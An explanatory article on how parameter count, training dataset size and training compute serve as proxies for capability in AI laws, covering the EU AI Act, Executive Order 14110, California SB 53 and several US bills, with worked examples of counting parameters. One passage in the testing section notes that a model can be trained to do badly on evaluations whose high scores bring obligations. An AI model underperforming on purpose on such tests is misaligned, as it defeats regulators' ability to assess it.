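# Parameter count and training dataset size as proxies for AI capability in regulatory definitions

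## Parameters, training data and why laws use stand-ins for capability

An artificial intelligence model's parameter count is the number of adjustable values it contains, and its training dataset size is the amount of text, images or other material the developer used to train it. Both tend to be larger in more capable models, and some lawmakers have used one or both in legal definitions meant to single out powerful models, usually alongside training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used in training. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mentions all three, while California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most advanced models, uses only training compute.

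Legislators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, so parameter count and training dataset size are useful to them only as far as they track these.

### Parameters, tokens and a training step

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which is the fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. SB 53 calls the parameters "model weights" and defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

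A language model takes in text as a series of tokens. A token is often a piece of a word, though a short common word may be a single token. During the main part of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large body of text.

A toy version fits on a page. Suppose a language has only two words, *tick* and *tock*, each of them one token, and suppose the model looks only at the last token before it predicts the next. It then needs four parameters: a score for *tick* and a score for *tock* when the last token was *tick*, and another two scores for when it was *tock*. A standard formula turns each pair of scores into probabilities. After *tick*, the probability of *tock* is

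e^(score of *tock*) / (e^(score of *tick*) + e^(score of *tock*)).

The developer starts with all four scores at zero, so the model gives each word a probability of one half. The training text begins "tick tock". One training step then goes as follows.

1. The model predicts. Given *tick*, it puts 0.5 on *tock*.
2. The training program measures the error, which researchers call the loss. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.
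3. The program works out how the loss would change if each score moved a little. For the correct token the answer is its probability minus one, here −0.5. For the other token it is simply the probability, +0.5.
4. The program moves each score the opposite way. With a step size of 1, the score for *tock* rises to 0.5 and the score for *tick* falls to −0.5.

The model now gives *tock* a probability of about 0.73, and the loss on this pair has dropped to 0.31. The two scores for what follows *tock* are still zero because the text has not yet reached that point.

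Commercial language models go through the same cycle with billions of parameters or more, and often trillions of tokens. They calculate their scores through many layers of arithmetic instead of looking them up in a table, and each step covers a large batch of text. The toy model still shows why parameters and data are separate limits, since a model can learn only patterns that its parameters can represent and that appear in its training text. More text would make the toy's four scores more accurate, but no amount would let it learn a pattern that depends on the last two tokens. For that it would need eight parameters, two for each of the four possible pairs. That larger model would learn little from a five-token text, which might not contain all four pairs.

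### Training compute is a total

The training step above took ten arithmetic operations, counting an exponential as one, so a thousand such steps would take ten thousand. The total number of operations over the whole of training is called the training compute. The standard unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, named after the format in which computers usually store non-whole numbers.

The total does not depend on how fast the computer is. A slow machine and a fast one that run the same thousand steps both perform ten thousand operations, but the fast one finishes sooner. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference between speed and total operations with the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. At its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. To reach 10^25, the figure in the AI Act, a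 developer would need roughly 53,000 of these chips for a week or about a thousand for a year, and in practice more, since chips rarely run at full speed.

The terms for total operations (FLOP) and operations per second (FLOPS or FLOP/s) are confusingly similar, and even specialists mix them up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes compute thresholds in terms of operations per second. Read literally, a threshold of 10^26 would apply only to a developer running about 320 billion A100s at once. Some legal thresholds do measure speed. American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s used millions of theoretical operations per second, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the threshold, and the government had to raise it repeatedly.

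Sources also differ somewhat on which operations belong in the total. SB 53 includes post-training, the further training that developers usually do after the main run, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, also includes it, along with the computation used to make synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They point out that fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total, and that a developer would have to measure again for every new version. That figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into post-training, so the exclusion is harder to defend now.

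### Why the line has to work before the model exists

Testing is the obvious way to identify powerful models, but some of the duties a legislator may want to impose begin before there is a model to test. For instance, a developer that must protect a valuable model from theft needs security in place during training. Release can also be hard to reverse. *Recital 112* of the AI Act notes that once a developer has published a model as open source, measures to comply with the Act may be more difficult to carry out.

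Developers can, by contrast, estimate inputs before training because they plan them. A large training run uses thousands of chips and a great deal of money, so developers have good reason to calculate the total compute in advance. The AI Act relies on this planning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their training compute before the large run starts, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission if the estimate crosses the threshold. SB 53 likewise covers a developer that has begun training and *intends* to use enough compute to cross its threshold. It also requires California's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, how well a person can determine before training whether the law will apply.

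Developers can to some extent forecast a model's capabilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and the Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence when a developer argues that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. Forecasts are less suitable as the main test of who has legal duties. Heim and Koessler judged forecasting highly unreliable in 2024 because forecasters disagreed so widely.

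Testing a finished model also has problems. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it when given a slightly different prompt. A developer can choose tests that the model does well on or, where a high score brings obligations, train the model to do badly. The most important abilities may also be discovered late. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after it is on the market.

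Laws also need a definition that people can apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that when a law's scope is vague, cautious companies comply with rules that were never meant for them, while others break the rules without knowing it. The Commission considered defining "general-purpose" models, meaning those competent at a wide range of distinct tasks, by a list of required capabilities. It concluded that no precise list was feasible and instead used a compute figure, together with the kinds of output the model can produce.

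### Proxies

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because it varies with another quantity that matters more but is hard to measure. Regulators often use proxies. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. User numbers can be counted, and they give some indication of how far a platform's failures would spread, although a platform does not suddenly become dangerous when it reaches 45 million users.

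Heim and Koessler link an AI model's training compute to its risk in three steps: compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so the errors accumulate, and Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

Capability does not always improve smoothly as loss falls. If a calculation has ten stages and any error ruins the answer, a model that gets each stage right 90% of the time will finish correctly about 35% of the time. At 99% accuracy per stage, it will finish correctly about 90% of the time. A regulator who watched only the loss might not anticipate such a large jump in capability from a modest gain in accuracy at each stage.

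A proxy can also become less accurate after a law adopts it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers who want to stay under a threshold may find ways to lower the measured number without lowering capability. Even when developers have no such intent, better training methods let them reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed compute threshold gradually corresponds to a higher level of capability.

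### Generality, capability and risk

Under Recital 111, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated risk. A threshold may predict one of these well and another badly.

Generality is the range of tasks a model can handle, and neither the number of training operations nor the number of parameters can show it. The European Commission gives the example of a speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 operations. The model meets the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model because it produces text and its training compute is ten times the figure in the test. But it is still not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do competently.

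Capability is how well a model performs when tested. A model trained with the same 10^24 operations on a broad range of web text is probably general-purpose in the Commission's view. It can draft letters, summarise reports and answer questions about history, but it may do all of that worse than the best models. Its compute is a tenth of the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The transcription model may well beat it at transcription. The legal standard is relative to the most advanced models, so the Commission expects it to rise as models improve.

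Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and much of it depends on factors outside the model. A model that is very good at finding security flaws in software probably makes the public safer if the software's maintainers get it first and have time to repair what it finds. The same model, with the same parameters and test scores, does a good deal of damage if criminals get it at the same time as the maintainers and hospitals take months to install repairs. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of malicious actors among the factors that matter, along with society's ability to cope with attacks and failures. They add that some risks, such as breaches of copyright or privacy, arise in models of any size.

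The AI Act uses "risk" more narrowly than this. It defines "systemic risk" as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and under the Commission's guidelines a developer cannot remove a model from the systemic-risk category by showing that it has put safeguards in place. In practice the category is therefore mostly about capability, so it is fairer to judge a numerical threshold by how well it identifies highly capable models than by how well it identifies risky ones.

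A model's capability can still change after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses the objection that capability can emerge from how people use a model. For example, a model given more computing time for each answer can often solve harder problems with the same parameters. The paper still considers compute thresholds a useful first screen at the training stage, but no substitute for rules on what happens afterwards. Parameter count and training dataset size have the same limitation, because they are also fixed before anyone uses the model.

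### Numbers that decide and numbers that an authority weighs

A law can use a number as a deciding threshold, with duties that apply once a model exceeds it. SB 53 does this by defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model (roughly, one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers can apply this rule themselves before training, without asking anyone. But nobody can correct the result in an individual case, even if a model just above the threshold is harmless or one just below it is dangerous.

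A number can also be one factor that an authority weighs with others. Article 51 of the AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, taking into account criteria listed in an annex. These include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset, but the annex sets no value for either. A developer whose model has fifty billion parameters therefore cannot tell from that count alone whether the model will be designated.

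The Act's compute threshold falls between these two uses. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but the developer may try to rebut the presumption. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission strongly advises developers to include the model's parameter count and training dataset size as evidence, with details of how they selected and processed the data.

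A threshold that decides by itself whether a law applies needs a definition exact enough that two honest people would calculate the same number. A factor weighed alongside other evidence can be rougher, since that evidence may correct it, but it has to add something the other evidence doesn't provide. The tolerable error also depends on the consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends cost and compute thresholds when crossing one only means registering a model with the government, because a mistake then does little harm and there may be no better proxy until agencies can evaluate AI risks well. The paper calls for carefully weighing costs and benefits before a law uses such a threshold to stop anyone from deploying a model.

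Most of this reasoning favours training compute. The Commission adds that compute already combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure, so a single threshold can replace two. Heim and Koessler largely agree, but note that compute does not reveal the quality of the data. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* is more favourable to keeping the other measures, arguing that "partially redundant backup metrics can still be useful". Their usefulness depends on what accurate, verifiable information a regulator can get from parameter count and data size that training compute does not already provide.

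## Where parameter counts and data size appear in law

In the European Union and the United States, no law on advanced AI models now in force makes its duties depend on parameter count alone. The EU's AI Act gives parameter count two supporting roles. In the United States, several texts from 2023 onwards include it in their definitions, but the only one still active is a bill in Congress. State laws on the most advanced models use training compute and company revenue instead.

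### The billion-parameter recital

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines lists the AI Act's two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider (a company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name) must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

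Parameter count first appears in the EU AI Act at the lower tier, which covers general-purpose models. The Act defines these models by their generality and competence across many tasks, without giving a number. Recital 98 adds that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data" using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervision, the right answers come from the data itself, as in next-token prediction, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

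A recital guides the interpretation of a law's articles but creates no duties of its own. A billion parameters is enough only in combination with a large amount of data, and the recital gives no figure for "large". A billion is also not a minimum, because the recital describes models that should qualify and leaves open whether a smaller one might.

### From parameters to operations

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that, for most practical purposes, replace this test with a compute threshold. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text or video from text. According to the Commission's FAQ, developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The new threshold therefore converts the old parameter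 figure into compute, but a provider can now apply the test without counting parameters.

The Commission first proposed a lower figure. In spring 2025 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, circulated a working document with a threshold of 10^22 operations for models that generate text or images. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, records the tenfold increase. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, the working document called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the AI Office was looking for other metrics that would be relatively easy to use.

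Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought even that was an understatement. Seinen objected that nobody knew how the Commission would audit a developer's compute, or how the total related to a model's importance or risk. Seinen also said the test was not neutral between technologies, since counting floating-point operations would make little sense for a model trained on a quantum computer. Returning to parameter counts would make auditing easier when the developer has published the model, but a parameter count is no better a measure of importance or risk, and using it also assumes a particular way of building AI.

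The two tests can classify the same model differently. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the Commission's worked examples. "Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters, and its training on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations. "Model H" has 1 billion parameters, but its training took 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Model A is nearly four times as large, yet it falls below the final threshold, while Model H is well above it. Recital 98 would probably cover both, because each has at least a billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by most standards. Both would also have exceeded the draft threshold of 10^22.

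Model A's legal position is still uncertain. The Commission accepts that a model below 10^23 may still be general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks well enough, and that a model above it may be too narrow to qualify, like the transcription model described earlier. The guidelines are also not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could give Recital 98 more weight than the Commission does.

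Compute has one practical advantage over parameter count. Companies often train existing models further, and the Commission needs a rule for when such a company becomes a provider itself. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. Parameter count could not distinguish heavy retraining from light, since fine-tuning usually changes the parameters' values but not their number.

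### Parameters and data as grounds for designation

A model can enter the upper tier, systemic risk, in two ways. The first is the presumption in Article 51 for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, it put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, and it said only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk at the time. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

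The second way is designation by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria that it "shall take into account":

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the dataset, "for example measured through tokens";
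- (c) the training compute, in operations or as indicated by other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- (e) benchmark results and other evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- (f) the model's reach in the EU market;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

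Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The annex does not rank or weight the criteria, so the Commission has to consider parameter count in every designation but could give it very little weight if the benchmark results supported a different conclusion.

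Because criterion (b) covers the "quality or size" of the dataset, the Commission can treat a small but carefully chosen dataset as a reason for designation. A simple token threshold would not allow this. Neither would compute or parameter count, so criterion (b) is the one place where the annex clearly adds something to those two measures. However, the annex does not define quality and gives a unit only for size.

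Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, but no sooner than six months after the decision. The Commission then applies the criteria in Annex XIII again. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

As of early December 2026, neither that list nor any designation under Annex XIII appears to be public, so there is no published decision showing how many parameters the Commission would consider large. More detailed rules may not come soon either. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document showing that the Commission had lowered the priority of several pieces of secondary legislation for the year, including one on the criteria for designating a model with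 systemic risk.

The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), and the European Commission can now fine providers. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 Commission regulation covers procedure, including how the Commission opens and closes cases and how a provider can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine.

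The first known enforcement step followed within weeks. On 29 August, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to model providers. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that more than thirty providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the first request concerned systemic risk.

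The Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. According to the analysis, a very large model that stays inside the laboratory may fall outside these rules, whatever its parameter count or training compute. The Commission reads the exclusion somewhat narrowly, and considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others.

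The Act also requires providers to describe their models' parameters and data. They must tell businesses that build on a model about its parameters and architecture, the type and origin of its training data, and how that data was curated. The documentation that the AI Office can request also covers training data and compute. Regulators can therefore obtain these facts without first setting a parameter threshold.

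### "Tens of billions" in the American executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the best-known parameter threshold in American policy. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out in full the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The model had to be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control.

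Because a model had to meet every condition, the parameter condition could only narrow this definition. A model with seven billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition even if it gave a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and so would a trillion-parameter model that was bad at every dangerous task. The phrase "tens of billions" was also imprecise. It might begin at ten billion or at twenty, so a developer with a fifteen-billion-parameter model could have argued either way.

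This had little practical effect because the order used a second definition for its reporting duties. Until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions for reporting, as the order required, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute was the sole test for general-purpose models. A developer could work out whether it had to report without counting parameters or judging how dangerous the model was.

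The order used parameter count to help describe a class of models and compute to determine who had obligations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and both definitions lost their effect.

### Three bills with a billion parameters

An earlier bill, Massachusetts's *Bill S.31* from 2023, relied much more heavily on parameter count. It applied to any generative model, text or otherwise, with a capacity of "at least one billion parameters". It contained no test of capability, compute or company size. Every company operating such a model would have had to register with the state's attorney general, carry out regular risk assessments, obtain people's consent before using their data, and either watermark the model's text or offer a way to check where it came from.

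The bill defined a parameter as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a model. This is far wider than the usual technical meaning because it seems to include settings that a user changes after training. Such a loose definition is a serious weakness in a bill that relies entirely on a parameter threshold.

According to a note in the text, the drafters wrote S.31 with the help of ChatGPT. Governing reported that the bill's sponsor wanted to demonstrate the technology's power and the need to regulate it, and compared the situation with the early years of Facebook, when governments failed to set proper guardrails. Neither the bill nor these remarks explain why the threshold was one billion parameters. *MA S31* (2023), an entry in LegiScan's legislation database, lists the bill as dead. A new draft, S.2539, replaced it in December 2023.

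The same number appeared that month in the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, a bill introduced in Congress by Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to write transparency rules for foundation models. Its definition of a foundation model closely resembled the executive order's but replaced "tens of billions" of parameters with "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters". The bill covered companies whose models produced more than 100,000 outputs a month or had more than 30,000 monthly users. Its findings concern copyright lawsuits and inaccurate or biased output. Fairly small models can also cause these problems, which may be why the drafters chose a lower figure than the order's, although the findings do not discuss the number.

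That bill is defunct, but Beyer introduced a successor on 26 March 2026 with Representatives Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8094, keeps the billion-parameter wording exactly, but it moves dangerous capability from the definition of a foundation model to a list of four alternative grounds for covering a company. The other three are more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, and training compute above 10^26 operations. LegiScan's *US HB8094* (2026) shows no step after the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

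The parameter figure would rarely matter for a company covered because of its compute, since models trained with 10^26 operations have far more than a billion parameters. It could matter for a small model in a very popular application. Suppose a translation app with 20 million monthly users relies on a model with 400 million parameters. The app passes the user threshold, but its model probably falls outside the definition of a foundation model, in which case the company would have no duties under the bill. The word "generally" leaves some doubt, because it suggests that a typical foundation model has a billion parameters without requiring that every one does.

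The FTC could update the bill's figures for users, downloads and compute by regulation, but only Congress could change the parameter count. This is a minor defect as long as the count serves to exclude very small models. It would be a larger one if the count decided who had duties, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a given number of parameters.

Both versions of the bill call for disclosure of dataset size. The 2026 text would require companies to broadly describe the size and composition of their training data and to provide information on the compute used to train and run the model. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

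### Compute and revenue in the state laws

California's legislators tried several definitions before they passed SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the May 2024 version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators added this performance test to keep the law useful as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would hold back innovation, they removed the performance test and required that a model both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

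The performance test extended the bill to powerful models that used little compute, while the cost test exempted models that used a lot of compute once computing became cheap. The drafters did not use parameter count or dataset size as the second measure in either version. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, kept the compute figure and replaced training cost with company revenue. All developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. A "large frontier developer", with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The legislature explains in its findings that it divided developers this way to keep track of the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges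 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

SB 53 treats parameters as property to protect. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased model weights, and theft of the weights can be a reportable incident if it leads to death or injury. The law's only criterion about data is that a foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", which concerns variety and sets no minimum size.

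The yearly review of these definitions could in principle bring other measures back. California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, whether the test is simple to apply, and whether the definition matches those in federal law. Parameter count might be simple to apply, but the department would still have to show that it identifies models at the frontier.

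New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also use compute and revenue to decide which developers they cover. According to Huxiu, the Illinois act expressly mentions development as well as deployment, and state law is moving towards control of the training process itself.

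### The federal bills of 2024 to 2026

Most recent proposals in Congress follow California in using a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* sets this threshold and also requires the model to be either broadly capable or designed for outputs in certain sensitive fields, including biology, nuclear development and cyber capabilities. A 2025 bill for a federal testing programme at the Department of Energy uses the same threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the figure as deliberately high, so that it covers only frontier models and not routine commercial AI.

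The most detailed of the current bills is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* of July 2026, which would create federal oversight of frontier developers. It contains no parameter threshold. Its definition of a foundation model copies California's three elements, including the broad dataset, and a frontier model is again one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, confirms that this total includes both the original run and later substantial modifications.

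Company size then determines the duties. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish a risk framework and pay for an annual independent audit. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, and would also face assessments by licensed verification organisations. An earlier discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, used revenue alone, with thresholds of $50 million and $500 million. Adding spending makes sense because a young laboratory may spend billions on training long before it earns much.

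That draft also defined an AI model as the set of parameter values that specify a mathematical function. Its drafters evidently understood what parameters are but did not use parameter count.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would review the compute thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only increase them. This would weaken compute as a proxy over time, because training keeps getting more efficient. There may be good reason to lower the figure or to add a second measure for models that need little compute, but either change would require a new act of Congress. An increase would be reasonable if 10^26 operations became routine and society had adapted to models trained with that much compute. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, with sponsors from both parties.

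### The texts compared

The table lists the main texts in roughly chronological order. "Decides" means that crossing the threshold brings a model or developer under the rule if it also meets any other conditions shown.

| Text | Measure | Number | Role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.31 (2023) | Parameters | 1 billion | Decides, for models that generate output | Dead |
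| Executive Order 14110 (2023), main definition | Parameters | "At least tens of billions" | One of several required features | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting rule | Compute | More than 10^26 | Decides | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 | Parameters | "Generally" at least 1 billion | Part of the definition; outputs or users decide coverage | Defunct |
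| AI Act, Recital 98 (2024) | Parameters and amount of data | 1 billion; none for data | Sign that a model is general-purpose | In force as a guide to interpretation |
| AI Act, Article 51 | Compute | More than 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities | In force |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters; quality or size of data | None | Two of seven factors for designation | In force; no public designation known |
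| California SB 1047, final version (2024) | Compute and training cost | More than 10^26 and $100 million | Decides | Vetoed |
| Commission guidelines (2025) | Compute and type of output | More than 10^23 | Indicative test for general-purpose models | In use, not binding |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Compute; revenue | More than 10^26; more than $500 million | Compute decides; revenue adds duties | Enacted |
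| H.R. 8094 (2026) | Parameters | "Generally" at least 1 billion | Part of the definition; users, downloads, compute or dangerous capability decide coverage | In committee |
| H.R. 9925 (2026) | Compute; revenue and AI spending | More than 10^26; two levels of company size | Compute decides; company size adds duties | In committee |

After the move from parameters to compute, some texts still used parameter counts, but for a different purpose. In S.31, a billion parameters triggered every duty. In Recital 98 and H.R. 8094, that number only helps separate general-purpose or foundation models from small, specialised ones, and another measure identifies the models that matter most. Three texts also use parameter counts to help identify the most powerful or dangerous models: the executive order and the 2023 transparency bill combined the count with a test of dangerous capability, and Annex XIII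 lists it as one of seven factors. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, policymakers tend to prefer compute because, of the three input measures, it correlates most closely with performance, and because developers find it difficult to manipulate.

Dataset size has had even less influence. None of these texts specifies a number of tokens, and most refer only to "broad" data, which describes variety rather than quantity. A huge archive of weather readings, for example, is not broad. Only Recital 98 and Annex XIII treat the quantity of data as evidence about a model.

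## What counts as a parameter, and who can check the count

Two people counting the parameters of an ordinary language model will get the same number. For some newer designs, their counts could differ by more than a factor of ten because it is unclear which stored values count as parameters. Outsiders can usually check the count only if the developer has published the model.

### Counting an ordinary transformer

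Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers that share the same design. A transformer's size depends mostly on the number of layers and its width, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive a simple rule for estimating the parameter count from these two values in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

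The parameters in a layer form rectangular grids called matrices. Attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, normally has four matrices, each with as many rows and columns as the width. That makes 4 × width² parameters. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's numbers to four times the width and another shrinks them back, so the pair has 8 × width² parameters. The layer therefore has 12 × width², and the whole stack has about

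12 × layers × width².

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The rule gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 173.9 billion parameters. The model also has a vocabulary table, with a row of 12,288 numbers for each of its 50,257 possible tokens, which adds 0.6 billion. A smaller table for the positions of tokens in the text adds 25 million, bringing the total to about 174.6 billion. The paper's figure is 175.0 billion, about 0.2% higher.

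The vocabulary table holds a small share of GPT-3's parameters, but nearly a third of the 125 million in the smallest version of the model. Kaplan and colleagues leave it out of their definition of model size because the relation between size and loss is cleaner without it. That is reasonable in research, but copying the definition into a law would change which models the law covers. A model with 24 layers, a width of 1,792 and GPT-3's vocabulary has about 925 million parameters without the table and 1.02 billion with it. Whether it reaches the billion-parameter figure in Recital 98 would depend on which definition a court preferred.

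### Total and active parameters

In a mixture of experts, a layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Suppose a layer has eight experts of the usual size, 8 × width² parameters each, and uses two per token. The layer has 4 × width² parameters for attention and 64 × width² for the experts, or 68 × width² in total. Only 20 × width² are active, meaning the model uses them to process a given token.

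The gap can be much wider in practice. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active. A threshold of 100 billion would cover it if all parameters counted, but not if only active ones did. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameter values, have since grown larger. The largest of the 93 used in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a mid-2026 study, was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters in total.

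A statute that gives a parameter count without specifying total or active parameters most likely means the total. Executive Order 14110 and H.R. 8094 both refer to the parameters that a model contains, and an idle expert is still part of the model. The total is also practical to use because anyone with the model's files can count it. The active count depends partly on how many experts the model uses, a setting that users who download an open-weight model can often change without altering any of its parameters.

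However, Heim and Koessler point out that a mixture of experts can greatly increase the parameter count without necessarily increasing capability. A developer needs the active count to estimate training compute, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre. A regulator may therefore want both the total and active counts, even if only one determines whether the law applies.

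### Values that a model reuses, looks up or drops

A model can use the same parameters more than once. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, one vocabulary table converts tokens into numbers at the start and helps score the possible next tokens at the end. Some transformers also run a token through the same layer repeatedly. If a model of GPT-3's shape used one layer 96 times, it would do about as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3 but store only 1.8 billion parameters in its layers. A threshold given only as a number would apply to the stored values, so this model would have fallen below the executive order's "tens of billions". Kaplan and colleagues tested several models that reuse parameters and found that they performed slightly better than standard models with the same parameter count but slightly worse than those with the same compute.

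A large lookup table can greatly increase a model's parameter count while adding hardly any arithmetic, because the model fetches only a few rows for each token. Ten million trained rows of 4,096 numbers each would add 41 billion parameters to a small model. Since training adjusts these values, a definition that sets a parameter threshold without saying how to count would probably include all of them. It would not include a database of documents that the model searches, even if the database contributed more to the answers.

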